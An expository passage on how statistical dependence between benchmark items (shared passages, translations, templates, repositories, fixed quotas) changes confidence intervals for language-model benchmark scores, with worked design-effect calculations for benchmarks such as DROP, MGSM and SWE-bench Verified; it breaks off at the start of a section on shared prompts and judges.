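# Confidence intervals for language-model benchmark scores when items or tokens are statistically dependent

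## What an error bar on a benchmark score claims

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items, such as exam questions or programming tasks, that researchers use to measure what a language model can do. A program, a person or another model grades the model's answer to each item, and the benchmark score is the average grade. Many benchmarks grade each answer 1 for right or 0 for wrong, while others allow partial credit. A different set of equally suitable items would have produced a somewhat different average, so careful evaluators put an error bar on the score, usually a 95% confidence interval. The standard formula for that interval treats the items as independent, but they are often related. Several questions may concern the same passage, come from one template, or go through the same prompt and automated grader, and the formula can then give an interval of the wrong width.

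The width matters because the gaps between leading models are small. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, counted 13 new records during 2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 software engineering tasks. The median record beat the previous one by 0.8 percentage points. In their snapshot, the top score was 79.2%, where the standard 95% interval for 500 items is about ±3.6 points. Comparing two models on the same items requires a different and usually narrower interval, but the records still look uncertain. Xu and colleagues estimate that luck in the draw of tasks inflates the top score by 0.9 points, which is larger than 7 of the 13 gains.

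### The imagined pool of items

A confidence interval is an interval for a particular quantity, called the estimand. The most common choice of estimand for benchmarks comes from *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), which treats the items as a random sample from a hypothetical, infinite super-population. The estimand is the model's average score over that super-population, written μ, and the score on the actual benchmark is an estimate of it. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024), which summarizes Miller's paper for a wider audience, calls the super-population a "question universe" and describes μ as the model's underlying skill, unaffected by which questions happened to be drawn.

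Such a pool is hypothetical, and benchmark builders rarely draw from anything like one. They write questions or collect them wherever they can find them. The super-population is therefore whatever larger set the items could plausibly represent, and it can be much smaller than the benchmark's name suggests. Few benchmarks make this as clear as *AusClinBench* (2026), a test of language models on Australian clinical policy, which states that its 95% intervals refer to the precise, checkable rules that its author would write, and not to clinical practice.

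### The standard error and the 95% interval

Write sᵢ for the score on item i, n for the number of items and s̄ for their average. If an evaluator could draw a fresh set of n items from the super-population again and again, s̄ would scatter around μ. The standard deviation of that scatter is the standard error. With only one benchmark in hand, the evaluator estimates it from the spread of the item scores:

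SE = √(V/n), where V = Σ(sᵢ − s̄)² / (n − 1)

When every score is 0 or 1, this is almost exactly √(s̄(1 − s̄)/n). The shortcut is not valid for partial credit. Miller notes that the Llama 3 technical report also used it for fractional scores, where it tends to overestimate the standard error. Both formulas assume independent items, and using either without checking that assumption gives the naive standard error.

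The step from a standard error to a confidence interval uses the central limit theorem. The theorem states that the average of many independent draws from one distribution with finite variance is approximately normal, whatever that distribution's shape (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025, *Position*). A normal variable falls within 1.96 standard deviations of its mean 95% of the time, which gives the 95% interval s̄ ± 1.96 × SE.

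A model that gets 700 of 1,000 items right has a naive standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3 / 1,000), or 1.45 percentage points, and a 95% interval of 70% ± 2.8 points, from 67.2% to 72.8%. *L2-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of 1,000 tasks in second-language education, follows Miller's recommendations and reports an interval of this type. It uses a multiplier from the t-distribution instead of the normal distribution, but at 1,000 items both are 1.96 to two decimals.

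### What the 95% refers to

The 95% in a 95% confidence interval describes the procedure that produces the interval. Jerzy Neyman, who introduced confidence intervals in 1934, defined them by their behaviour over repeated samples. A 95% procedure produces intervals that contain the true value in 95% of repetitions. The share that an actual procedure achieves is its coverage. *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals* distinguishes the procedure, which is random, from any one reported interval, which is fixed.

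The model's true accuracy in the example is either between 67.2% and 72.8% or outside that range. As *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* explains, assigning a probability to this particular range requires a prior distribution over the accuracies the model might have. Most readers nevertheless take the interval to mean that the true accuracy has a 95% chance of lying inside it. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) reviews 55 studies of how people read statistical results. In one of them, 562 Dutch students and researchers judged six false statements about a confidence interval. About 2% recognised all six as false, and experience made practically no difference.

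About 83% of repeat experiments land inside the first experiment's 95% interval, so it is also a mistake to expect 95% of them to. A second benchmark of 1,000 items from the same pool has its own sampling error, which makes the standard error of the difference between the two scores √2 times that of either score. The interval extends 1.96 standard errors of one score on each side, which is only 1.39 standard errors of the difference. The same model would therefore score outside its earlier interval about one time in six through sampling error alone.

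Evaluators can measure coverage directly in simulations, where they know the true value. Bowyer and colleagues simulated independent right-or-wrong items and found that nominal 95% intervals from the central limit theorem contained the true value 92.5% of the time with 100 items. This shortfall comes only from the small sample and shrinks as items are added. Dependence can also lower coverage, and adding items does not always fix that.

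### What independence removes

The reason lies in the variance of an average, which is the square of its standard error. For any n scores, dependent or not,

Var(s̄) = (1/n²) × [ Σᵢ Var(sᵢ) + Σᵢ Σⱼ≠ᵢ Cov(sᵢ, sⱼ) ]

The first sum adds up the variances of the item scores. The second adds up the covariances over all pairs of different items, where Cov(sᵢ, sⱼ) = E[sᵢsⱼ] − E[sᵢ]E[sⱼ] and E is the expected value. For right-or-wrong items, E[sᵢsⱼ] is the chance that the model gets both items right. If the items are independent, that chance is the product of the two separate chances, so every covariance is zero and the second sum is zero. If all scores also have the same variance σ², the formula reduces to σ²/n, and the naive standard error estimates its square root.

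For a benchmark of 1,000 items, the formula includes 1,000 variances and 999,000 covariances (each pair counts twice, once in each order). An average correlation of 0.001 between items, far too weak to notice in any single pair, therefore adds 999σ² to the 1,000σ² from the variances and nearly doubles the total. The ratio of the true variance to the variance under independence is called the design effect. Here it is about 2, so the correct interval in the example would be ±4.0 points instead of ±2.8.

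Scores covary positively whenever something that varies between repetitions pushes several of them in the same direction. A hard passage lowers the scores on all the questions about it. In longer interactions, earlier responses affect later prompts, and separate requests may share a cache or a snapshot of retrieved documents. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) states that independence is an assumption that needs justification and that counting more tests does not establish it.

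The worst case is a cause that affects every item. Suppose each repetition of the experiment includes a fresh choice of prompt wording and grading model, which gives every pair of items the same covariance c. The variance of the average is then σ²/n + (1 − 1/n)c. The naive formula captures roughly the first term, which shrinks as n grows, while the second approaches c. A larger benchmark therefore gives a narrower interval around a score that is hardly more certain than before. Simulations in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) support the expectation that the coverage of naive intervals gets worse as items are added.

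Negative covariances make the naive interval too wide, and they typically come from quotas. Suppose half the items in a super-population are easy (the model gets 90% right) and half are hard (50% right), so that the model's overall accuracy is 70%. A builder who takes exactly 500 of each can't end up with 530 hard items, as could happen with random sampling. If one place on the benchmark goes to an easy item, each other place is slightly more likely to go to a hard one, so the scores in different places are slightly negatively correlated. The variance per item falls from 0.21 to the average variance within the two groups, (0.09 + 0.25)/2 = 0.17, and the correct interval is ±2.6 points instead of the naive ±2.8. More generally, a lemma in *Rank-Reliable Teacher-Guided Fitness Approximation for Expensive Evolutionary Optimization* (2026) gives the variance under proportional quotas as σ²/n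 times one minus the share of σ² that lies between the groups, so it never exceeds σ²/n.

### Unequal difficulty is not dependence

Item scores can be "independent and identically distributed", as the basic central limit theorem requires, even though real benchmarks mix trivial items with nearly impossible ones. The phrase describes the draws before anyone knows which items came up. If each item comes from the same super-population without regard to the others, the draws are independent, and they are identically distributed because each is as likely as any other to produce a hard item.

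The naive formula already includes the variation in difficulty across items. Miller works through a case in which the model's chance of success, x, varies evenly across items from 0 to 1. The variation in difficulty (the data noise) contributes Var(x) = 1/12, and the model's inconsistency on a given item (the prediction noise) contributes the average of x(1 − x), which is 1/6. Together they make 1/4, the variance of a fair coin toss, which is also what the formula s̄(1 − s̄) gives at a score of 50%. An evaluator who sees only zeros and ones cannot tell this benchmark from one on which every item is a coin toss, but doesn't need to in order to calculate the error bar on μ.

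Item difficulty starts to matter when the evaluator wants the model's accuracy on the benchmark's own items rather than on the super-population they come from. *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation* (Ye, 2026) gives the extreme case of a model that always solves half the items and never solves the other half. It scores 50% on every run, yet for 1,000 such items the naive interval is ±3.1 points. NIST's *New Report* (2026) likewise distinguishes "benchmark accuracy" on the fixed items from "generalized accuracy" over the super-population. The naive interval is valid for generalized accuracy but too wide for benchmark accuracy.

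Bowyer and colleagues take the stricter view that data from two different sub-tasks of a benchmark cannot be independent and identically distributed, so each sub-task should have its own interval. That seems too strong as a general rule. Items drawn at random from a pool of mixed subjects are independent and identically distributed. If the builder fixed the number of items per subject, the scores are no longer identically distributed, but the intervals then tend to be too wide, as with the quotas above. The more serious error is an interval that is too narrow, which can happen when the sub-tasks are themselves a sample from many that the builder might have chosen. Scores on items from the same sub-task are then correlated, like scores on items that share a passage.

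### A bound that holds at any sample size

The central limit theorem is a statement about large n. A deviation bound is an alternative that needs no such approximation: it is a guaranteed upper limit, valid at any sample size, on the chance that a quantity strays from its mean by a given amount. Wassily Hoeffding proved the best-known one in 1963, in *Probability Inequalities for Sums of Bounded Random Variables* (reprinted 1994). For independent scores between 0 and 1, the two-sided form that MathWorld's *Hoeffding Inequality* gives for sums becomes, for an average,

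P(|s̄ − E[s̄]| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²)

Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 and solving for ε gives √(ln 40 / (2n)). For 1,000 items that is 0.043, so the interval for the model with 70% accuracy is ±4.3 points, compared with ±2.8 from the central limit theorem. The evaluator would need nearly 2,300 items to bring Hoeffding's interval down to ±2.8.

Hoeffding's interval is wider because its guarantee depends only on the range of the scores, not on how much they actually vary, so it must hold for the most variable scores that fit in the range. The bound therefore replaces each score's variance with a variance proxy of 1/4, the largest variance a score between 0 and 1 can have. The actual variance is 0.21 at 70% accuracy and under 0.05 at 95%. At 95% accuracy, the central limit theorem gives a margin of ±1.4 points, while Hoeffding's stays at ±4.3. Mathematicians have since tightened the inequality,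 though according to Bentkus (2004), in *On Hoeffding's inequalities*, the original results were not improved until 1995.

Hoeffding's inequality does not require scores to be identically distributed, so it applies to fixed items of unequal difficulty, but it does require the scores to be independent. Suppose a benchmark consists of 1,000 copies of one question, and the model answers once and repeats that answer. It can only score 0% or 100%. If the model had a 70% chance of answering correctly, an interval of ±4.3 points around the score would always miss the true value of 70%.

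### Items and tokens

A language model writes its answer as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and chooses each one based on those before it, so the tokens of an answer are strongly dependent. This dependence does not by itself invalidate the error bar when the grader scores each answer as a whole, because each answer then enters the average as a single number sᵢ. The dependence between tokens affects the chance that the answer is right, and therefore Var(sᵢ), but it creates no covariance between that item's score and any other's.

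Dependence between items should make the interval for their average score wider or narrower, by an amount that depends on how strongly the scores move together. Dependence between tokens is a separate issue, and it affects how far a quantity computed from the tokens of an answer can stray from its mean.

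## How correlated items shrink the effective sample

Suppose a reading benchmark has 1,000 questions about 100 passages, ten to a passage. Each passage's questions form a cluster, a group of items whose scores may be correlated. Some passages are easier for the model than others, so its score on one question helps predict its scores on the other nine. The 1,000 scores therefore contain less information about the model's accuracy than scores on 1,000 unrelated questions would. Survey statisticians worked out decades ago how to calculate this loss, because they had the same problem when they sampled several households from one village.

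### Intraclass correlation

The intraclass correlation, ρ, is the correlation between the scores of two items from the same cluster. In the simplest model, where each cluster has its own average and items vary independently around it, ρ is also the share of the total variance that lies between clusters. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (Anglin, 2026) defines it this way for models that classify several texts by each author.

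For right-or-wrong items, let p be the model's chance of success on the questions about a given passage. Two scores from the same passage covary only because p differs between passages, so

ρ = Var(p) / (μ(1 − μ))

If the model gets 90% right on half of the passages and 50% right on the other half, its overall accuracy is 70%. Var(p) is 0.2² = 0.04 and the total variance is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, so ρ is 0.04 / 0.21 ≈ 0.19. The correlation is low despite the 40-point gap in accuracy because right-or-wrong scores also vary a great deal within each passage. ρ would reach 1 only if the model got every question right on some passages and every question wrong on the rest.

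### From ρ to the design effect

The variance of an average is 1/n² times the sum of all the variances and covariances. Take n items in clusters of m, each item with variance σ². The variances add up to nσ². Each item shares its cluster with m − 1 others and has covariance ρσ² with each of them, so the covariances add up to n(m − 1)ρσ². Pairs from different clusters add nothing. The result is

Var(s̄) = (σ²/n) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

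The factor in square brackets is the design effect, and the standard error grows by its square root. Dividing the number of items by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent items that would give the same precision:

n_eff = n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

In the example, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.19 = 2.71. The 1,000 questions give about as much information as 368 independent ones, so the 95% interval is ±4.7 points instead of the naive ±2.8.

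At ρ = 0 the design effect is 1, and the naive standard error is correct no matter how many questions share a passage. At ρ = 1 the design effect is m and the effective sample size is the number of clusters, so nine of every ten questions in the example would be redundant.

Between these limits, adding questions to the same passages soon adds little precision. With k clusters and ρ above zero, the effective sample size cannot exceed k/ρ, however large m becomes. For 100 passages and ρ = 0.19, that maximum is about 526. A benchmark builder who needs more precision has to find new passages.

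An effective sample size matches only the variance. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) points out that putting n_eff into a formula for independent right-or-wrong trials is only an approximation, and recommends a model that includes ρ directly. The approximation works reasonably well in a simulation by Anglin, where accuracy averaged 90% and varied between authors with a standard deviation of 10 points, making ρ about 0.1. With three texts per author, the design effect is about 1.2, and an interval that ignores it should contain the true value about 92% of the time. This is close to the average coverage of Anglin's bootstrap intervals that treated the texts as independent. With 30 texts per author, the same formula predicts coverage of only about two thirds.

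### What survey research adds

Leslie Kish coined the term "design effect" in 1965, according to *Estimating components of design effects for use in sample design*, a chapter by Kalton, Brick and Lê in a United Nations handbook on household surveys. Survey organisations interview several households in one area to save travel, but this makes their estimates less precise because neighbours tend to resemble each other.

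Kish, Groves and Krotki (1976), in *Sampling Errors for Fertility Surveys*, calculated design effects for about 30 to 40 variables in each of eight surveys from five countries. They advise researchers planning a new survey to borrow ρ from an old one rather than the design effect, which also depends on cluster size. Benchmark builders can do the same. If an earlier test with ten questions per passage had ρ = 0.19, a new one with three similar questions per passage should have a design effect of about 1.4. Maurice Kendall wrote in the foreword that ρ in surveys can be expected to lie between zero and 0.2.

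A design effect is specific to an estimate, as Kalton and colleagues stress, so the same sample can have many. On a benchmark, each model has its own, because passages that are hard for one model may not be hard for another. *The Exceedance Design Effect* (2026) gives an example that uses 946 documents to estimate the share of sentences scoring below a cutoff. Drawing whole documents instead of single sentences reduced the effective sample size by a factor of 3.1 when the cutoff was at the 80% level, but only 1.6 at the 95% level.

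The formula also assumes clusters of equal size. When sizes vary a lot, m should be the average cluster size weighted by size, Σm²/Σm, because most items are in the larger clusters. Kalton and colleagues take five clusters of 10, 10, 20, 20 and 40 households with ρ = 0.05. The plain average of 20 gives a design effect of 1.95, while the weighted average of 26 gives 2.25. The two averages can differ more in collections of text. The 946 documents average 14.8 sentences each, but the weighted average is 26.4.

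### Passages, translations and templates

Reading benchmarks are the clearest case of clustering. DROP's questions require counting, sorting or arithmetic over a paragraph, and RACE-H's passages and questions come from high-school English exams. In both, a model that misreads a passage can get several questions about it wrong.

Translation also creates clusters. MGSM consists of 250 grade-school mathematics problems, each translated into ten languages, and a problem that needs a tricky step needs it in every language. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) compared item difficulty across 11 language versions of MGSM and reports a Kendall's W, a measure of agreement between rankings, of 0.52 to 0.54. That corresponds to an average rank correlation of almost 0.5 between two languages. Related languages do not account for all of the agreement. When the six Indo-European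 languages are removed, the average rank correlation among the remaining five is about 0.44. W itself rose slightly, but it tends to be higher when there are fewer rankings to compare. These correlations are between difficulty estimates, not between one model's scores, so they show that MGSM's items are clustered but do not give ρ for any model.

Templates are a third source of correlation. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* notes that safety-test prompts often come from a modest number of templates and paraphrase families. A model that resists one version of a request will probably resist the next. Even ρ = 0.1 gives a design effect of 1.9 for families of 10 prompts and 3.4 for families of 25.

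Miller measured how much clustering matters on DROP, MGSM and RACE-H by dividing the clustered standard error by the naive one. The clustered standard error uses the scores to estimate the covariances within clusters. The square of the ratio is the design effect. The last three columns of the table are calculated from Miller's figures, but Miller does not report them. The calculations assume that all clusters on a benchmark are the same size and that the clustered standard error is correct.

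| Benchmark | Items | Clusters | Clustered / naive standard error | Implied ρ | Effective sample size | Coverage of naive 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 3.05 | 0.54 | 1,034 | 48% |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 1.88 | 0.28 | 707 | 70% |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 1.10 | 0.09 | 2,891 | 93% |

On DROP, the naive 95% interval would miss the true value about half the time. RACE-H has little more than a third as many questions as DROP but nearly three times the effective sample size, because its questions are spread over more passages and its ρ is low. DROP's effective sample size is also close to its ceiling of 588/0.54, or about 1,090, so even a hundred questions on every passage would not have made the score noticeably more precise.

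The implied ρ for DROP is probably too high because its passages have different numbers of questions. If the size-weighted average number of questions per passage were 1.5 times the plain average of 16.4, ρ would be about 0.35. The ratio of 3.05 does not depend on the assumption that passages have equal numbers of questions.

These first measurements date from 2024 and used Anthropic models that Miller does not name. The ratios could well differ for current models. Newer studies have measured ρ on other material. For example, *Who Gets Named* (2026) found a ρ of 0.258 among 20 answers to the same prompt, which reduced the effective sample from 2,400 answers to 407.

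### DiagnosticIQ: 118 rules and thousands of questions

*DiagnosticIQ* (De Silva, Patel and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger design effect. The benchmark tests whether models can recommend maintenance for industrial equipment such as chillers and boilers. Its 6,690 multiple-choice questions all come from 118 expert-written rules, each of which links sensor conditions to a set of possible actions. A program generated the questions by listing the combinations of conditions that trigger a rule, pairing them with the rule's actions and with wrong options from other rules, and inserting the result into one of ten prompt wordings.

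The clustering analysis uses the 5,180 questions that ask for the most relevant action, about 44 per rule. It reports an average ρ of 0.896 within a rule, a design effect of about 40 and an effective sample size of 127 to 133.

Dividing all 6,690 questions by 40 gives 167 instead, but the design effect of 40 applies only to the 5,180 questions in the analysis, and 5,180/40 is about 130. If ρ stayed the same, using the full benchmark would raise the number of questions per rule to 57 and the design effect to about 51, so the effective sample size would again be 131. With ρ this high, the effective sample size is already close to its ceiling of 118/0.896 ≈ 132, so adding more questions per rule makes almost no difference.

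The ρ of 0.9 is harder to accept, because it implies that a model would get nearly everything right or nearly everything wrong on most rules. De Silva and colleagues found that, for the average model, only 18.8% of rules had an accuracy of at most 10% or at least 90%. The standard deviation of accuracy across rules averaged 0.222. For a model with 75% accuracy, a ρ of 0.9 would require a standard deviation of about 0.41, whereas 0.222 implies a ρ of roughly 0.2 to 0.25.

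Their confidence intervals support the same conclusion. Intervals calculated from the 118 rule averages have a mean half-width of 4.14 points, 3.2 times the 1.28 points for intervals that treat questions as independent. This ratio implies a design effect of about 10 and an effective sample size of about 500. A design effect of 40 would make the intervals more than six times as wide. The paper calls this a "looser bound", but the two methods estimate nearly the same uncertainty, so the widths they imply should not differ by a factor of two.

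One possible explanation is that 0.896 is the reliability of a rule's average score, not the correlation between two single questions. Reliability here is the share of the variation in rule averages that reflects real differences between rules. It equals mρ / [1 + (m − 1)ρ], which is 0.92 for m = 44 questions and ρ = 0.2. Even if this explanation is wrong, 10 is the more credible design effect.

Even a design effect of 10 is enough to make the top models hard to tell apart. De Silva and colleagues also rated the models by comparing them head to head on every question, and computed intervals by resampling questions as if they were independent. The leading model, Claude Opus 4.6, had an interval of 1711 to 1742, entirely above GPT-5.4's 1678 to 1708. When they instead compared accuracies rule by rule, no two of the four leading models differed significantly at the 5% level.

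The gap between the top two models was not significant even before accounting for clustering. The p-value, the chance of a gap at least this large between two equally good models, was 0.15 with all questions treated as independent. It rose to 0.51 when rules, rather than questions, were treated as the independent units.

### Fixed quotas per category

Groups of similar items can also make a score more precise than the naive standard error suggests. As in the earlier example of easy and hard items, this happens when the builder fixes the number of items from each category, which statisticians call stratified sampling. *LLM-based Relevance Assessment for Web-Scale Search Evaluation at Pinterest* (2025) uses stratified sampling to measure search quality. It splits the variance into a part within query categories and a part between them, and stratification removes the part between categories.

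When the quotas match each category's share of the super-population, the design effect is the average variance within categories divided by the total variance. For the 500 easy and 500 hard items, it is 0.17/0.21 = 0.81, so the 1,000 items give the same precision as 1,235 independent ones.

The same difference in difficulty produced the design effect of 2.71 in the passage example. There, the number of hard passages was random, and each contained ten hard questions. If the builder had chosen exactly 50 easy and 50 hard passages, the design effect would have fallen to 0.81. Real passages don't divide neatly into easy and hard, and a builder rarely knows in advance which ones a model will find hard. Still, Kalton and colleagues show that stratifying the clusters can improve precision substantially when the clusters are large.

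Quotas that do not match the super-population can reduce precision. Kalton and colleagues consider a country with 80% of its people in one region and 20% in another, and a survey that interviews 1,000 in each. The national average has to give more weight to each answer from the larger region. If the two regions have similar averages and variances, the design effect is 1.36, and the 2,000 interviews have an effective sample size of only 1,471. Benchmark builders use both proportional and equal quotas. *LLM Benchmark Compression via Maximum Independent Set Prompt Selection on Proximity Graphs* (2026) tested both for drawing smaller versions of three benchmarks, and reports that equal quotas had higher variance when the benchmarks were cut heavily. However, equal quotas are not a problem if the estimand gives every category the same weight.

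Ignoring quotas usually distorts the interval less than ignoring clusters. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (2026) drew ten random questions from each of 50 subjects in MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Suppose a model averages 70% on such a test and its accuracy varies between subjects with a standard deviation of 10 points. The variance between subjects is 0.01 of a total 0.21, or 4.8%. If the estimand is average accuracy over exactly those 50 subjects, the design effect is 0.95 and the naive interval is only about 2.5% too wide. If the 50 subjects represent a larger population, they are clusters with ρ = 0.048, the design effect is 1.43, and the correct interval is about 20% wider than the naive one. The scores are the same in both cases, so the right interval depends on whether a repeat of the test would use the same 50 subjects or draw new ones.

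## Which parts of a test count as a random sample

The argument for widening an interval when items share a passage, a template or a subject has three premises:

- The clusters on the benchmark are a sample from a larger set of clusters.
- The evaluator's claim is about that larger set.
- Scores on items from the same cluster are correlated.

If all three are true, a repeat of the test would use new clusters, some easier for the model and some harder, and the interval has to account for that variation. Only the correlation can be seen in the scores. Whether the clusters are a sample depends on how the builder put the test together, and the larger set matters only if the evaluator wants to make a claim about it.

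### What follows when a premise is false

In the earlier example of 1,000 reading questions, ten on each of 100 passages, with ρ = 0.19, the 95% interval is ±4.7 points if all three premises are true. If scores on the same passage were uncorrelated, the naive interval of ±2.8 points would be right.

Now suppose questions on the same passage are still correlated, but the builder drew single questions at random from a large pool, and some happen to share a passage. Each question could have come from any passage, whatever the other draws were, so the draws are independent and the naive interval is correct. *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?* (Abadie, Athey and colleagues, 2022) uses a case like this to reject the common beliefs that correlation within clusters is enough to require clustered standard errors and that using them unnecessarily does no harm. The clustered formula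 includes the correlation between questions on the same passage and so widens the interval, even though the questions were drawn independently.

The test may instead cover every passage of interest. A repeat of the test would then use new questions on the same passages, so differences between passages add no uncertainty, and the interval is ±2.6 points.

The test may also cover only a share f of the passages of interest. With k passages, differences between them contribute ρσ²/k to the variance of the average, and differences within them contribute (1 − ρ)σ²/n. Sampling passages without replacement multiplies the contribution from differences between passages by 1 − f. With m questions per passage, the design effect becomes

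1 + (m − 1)ρ − f·m·ρ

This reduces to the usual formula when f is 0 and to 1 − ρ when f is 1. If the 100 passages are half of all the passages that exist, the design effect is 1.76 and the interval is ±3.8 points.

Finally, the passages may be a sample even though the evaluator's claim is only about these 100, in which case the interval is again ±2.6 points. If the claim is only about these 1,000 questions, the only remaining uncertainty is prediction noise, the variation in the model's answers from one attempt to the next. The interval is then at most ±2.6 points, and zero for a model that always answers the same way.

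| What a repeat of the test would change | Design effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Passages and questions, from an unlimited supply of passages | 2.71 | ±4.7 points |
| Passages and questions, from 200 passages in all | 1.76 | ±3.8 points |
| Questions, each drawn singly from a large pool | 1 | ±2.8 points |
| Questions, on the same 100 passages | 0.81 | ±2.6 points |
| Only the model's answers | 0 to 0.81 | ±0 to ±2.6 points |

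In an earlier version of their paper, Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2017) simulated a population of 10 million units in 100 clusters and drew a random sample of about 1% of the units 10,000 times. They estimated the average effect of a treatment that raised the outcome by 1 in half of the clusters and lowered it by 1 in the others. Ordinary 95% intervals contained the true value 95% of the time. Clustered standard errors were about seven times as large as ordinary ones, and the intervals based on them almost always contained the true value.

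If those 100 clusters had been drawn at random from 1,000, the clustered standard errors would have been correct. The paper describes both kinds of standard error as correct "but for different estimands". A sample looks the same either way, so an evaluator cannot choose between the two kinds by testing the scores.

An estimate of a treatment effect needs clustered standard errors if whole clusters receive the same treatment, even when the units are a random sample. This reason for clustering does not apply to a single model's score. For example, an evaluator who compares two prompt wordings needs to cluster by passage if all ten questions on a passage get the same wording.

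Miller's advice fits this analysis because it recommends clustered standard errors for questions "drawn in related groups", not for all questions whose scores correlate. But Miller assumes that the clusters are independent draws, which in effect sets f to zero. An evaluator who uses the formula therefore assumes that the benchmark's clusters are a small part of a much larger set.

### These items or new ones

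The choice between benchmark accuracy (on the fixed items) and generalized accuracy (on all similar items) is the same one, applied to single items instead of clusters. A NIST report covering 22 models and three benchmarks illustrates the consequences with GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Intervals for generalized accuracy were wider, and some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, because one model can be demonstrably better at these questions while it remains unclear which would do better on new ones.

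Two BIG-Bench Hard tasks show why the score alone does not determine both intervals. A group of models averaged about 83% on both word problems about small tables and judging whether arguments are logically valid. On the table problems, the models answered more consistently when given the same question again, but their accuracy varied more from question to question. With equal numbers of questions and one answer to each, the naive interval for generalized accuracy would be the same for both tasks. The interval for benchmark accuracy would be narrower for the table problems, because the score would change less if the models answered the same questions again.

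### A published driving test

Some driving tests take their questions from a published list. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives this as an example of a test where evaluators can ignore data noise, the variation that comes from which questions were drawn. They can ignore it because they are making a claim only about the listed questions.

Wang also describes two models that answer 100 true-or-false questions with no randomness in their answers, one getting 50 right and the other 52. If the 100 questions are a sample, the number right has a standard deviation of 5, so a lead of two is very little evidence that one model is better. If they are the complete published list, the second model gets exactly two more right and the error bar is zero. Topics such as road signs and right of way may well form correlated clusters on such a list, but no other topics could have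 been drawn, so the correlation does not affect the error bar.

The score again has sampling error if the evaluator asks only a random subset of the questions. Suppose the evaluator draws 200 questions at random from a list of 1,000, and a model with no randomness in its answers gets 90% of them right. The naive interval is ±4.2 points. Since the model's results on a fifth of the list are already known, the correct interval is narrower by a factor of √(1 − 0.2), or ±3.7 points. Grouping by topic would affect the interval only if the evaluator drew whole topics instead of single questions.

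Wang considers such cases exceptional, because most evaluations are meant to measure an ability, not knowledge of particular questions. That seems right for most benchmarks. But a company that tests a model on the complete set of forms it needs to process is in the same position as the learner driver.

### MGSM: sampled problems, chosen languages

MGSM consists of 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages, so its 2,500 items can be clustered by problem or by language. We can reasonably treat the problems as a sample, since nobody cares about these 250 in particular, but the ten languages were chosen deliberately. An evaluator who wants to make a claim about accuracy on similar problems in these ten languages should therefore cluster by problem, not by language.

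In practice, this means averaging each problem's ten scores and treating the 250 averages as the data. Miller's standard errors for MGSM were 1.62 points with clustering by problem and 0.86 without, which give 95% intervals of ±3.2 and ±1.7 points. The unclustered figure implies an accuracy of roughly 75%. At that accuracy, the standard error for a single language would be about 2.7 points, without clustering because each problem appears only once. Testing in ten languages instead of one therefore reduces the standard error from about 2.7 to 1.6 points, not to 0.86.

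A claim about languages in general would also have to account for variation between languages. If accuracy varied between languages with a standard deviation of 8 points, drawing ten languages at random would contribute a standard error of 8/√10, or 2.5 points. Combined with the 1.62 points from the problems, this would give a total standard error of 3.0 points and an interval of nearly ±6 points. But this calculation assumes random draws, and the benchmark's builders selected the languages. If they favoured languages with plenty of training text, average accuracy in other languages could be far below that interval. It is better to name the ten languages and limit the claim to them.

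### SWE-bench Verified: 500 issues, 12 repositories

The 500 programming tasks in SWE-bench Verified come from issues in just 12 open-source Python repositories. Both Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page and *Agentic Software Issue Resolution with Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, give these counts. Each repository has its own conventions, tests and typical bugs, so a model that does well on one issue may have an advantage on others from the same repository.

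Xu and colleagues recorded a top score of 79.2%, which has a naive interval of ±3.6 points. This interval is about right for a claim about similar issues in these 12 repositories. It could be slightly too wide if the builders would keep the same number of issues per repository if they built the benchmark again.

If the claim is about Python repositories in general, the 12 repositories are a sample. If ρ were 0.05, accuracy would vary between repositories with a standard deviation of about 9 points. With repositories of equal size, the design effect would then be 3.0 and the interval ±6.2 points. But the repositories are very unequal. *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update* (Willison, 2026) lists 850 Django tasks, 386 from sympy and 229 from scikit-learn among the 2,294 in the full SWE-bench, from which the 500 come. With shares like these, the 12 repositories are equivalent to at most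 about five of equal size. The design effect would be at least 5.7 and the interval at least ±8.5 points, more than ten times the median gain of 0.8 points between records.

These figures depend on an assumed ρ, and they treat well-known open-source projects as a random sample of all the repositories of interest. Intervals computed from these projects don't support claims about a company's private code. Later benchmarks draw their tasks from more repositories. For example, the survey lists SWE-Bench++ with 11,133 tasks from 3,971 repositories. That is fewer than three tasks per repository on average, so a ρ of 0.05 would give a design effect of only about 1.1 if every repository had the same number of tasks.

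SWE-bench Verified has also lost much of its credibility for other reasons. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) described the benchmark as increasingly contaminated, meaning that tasks and solutions had appeared in training data. OpenAI also audited the 27.6% of tasks that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of these, or about 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, had faulty tests that reject working solutions. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" and runs only the 484 tasks that work reliably on its systems. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement but later estimated that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks are broken too.

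Contamination also affects the choice of estimand. Memorised answers are not a problem on a driving test with published questions, because the claim is only about those questions. On SWE-bench Verified, they bias the score upward as an estimate of accuracy on new issues, and neither a naive nor a clustered standard error measures this bias.

### What every item shares

When every item goes through the same prompt wording or the same judge model, the whole benchmark behaves like one big cluster.

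Write the score on item i as

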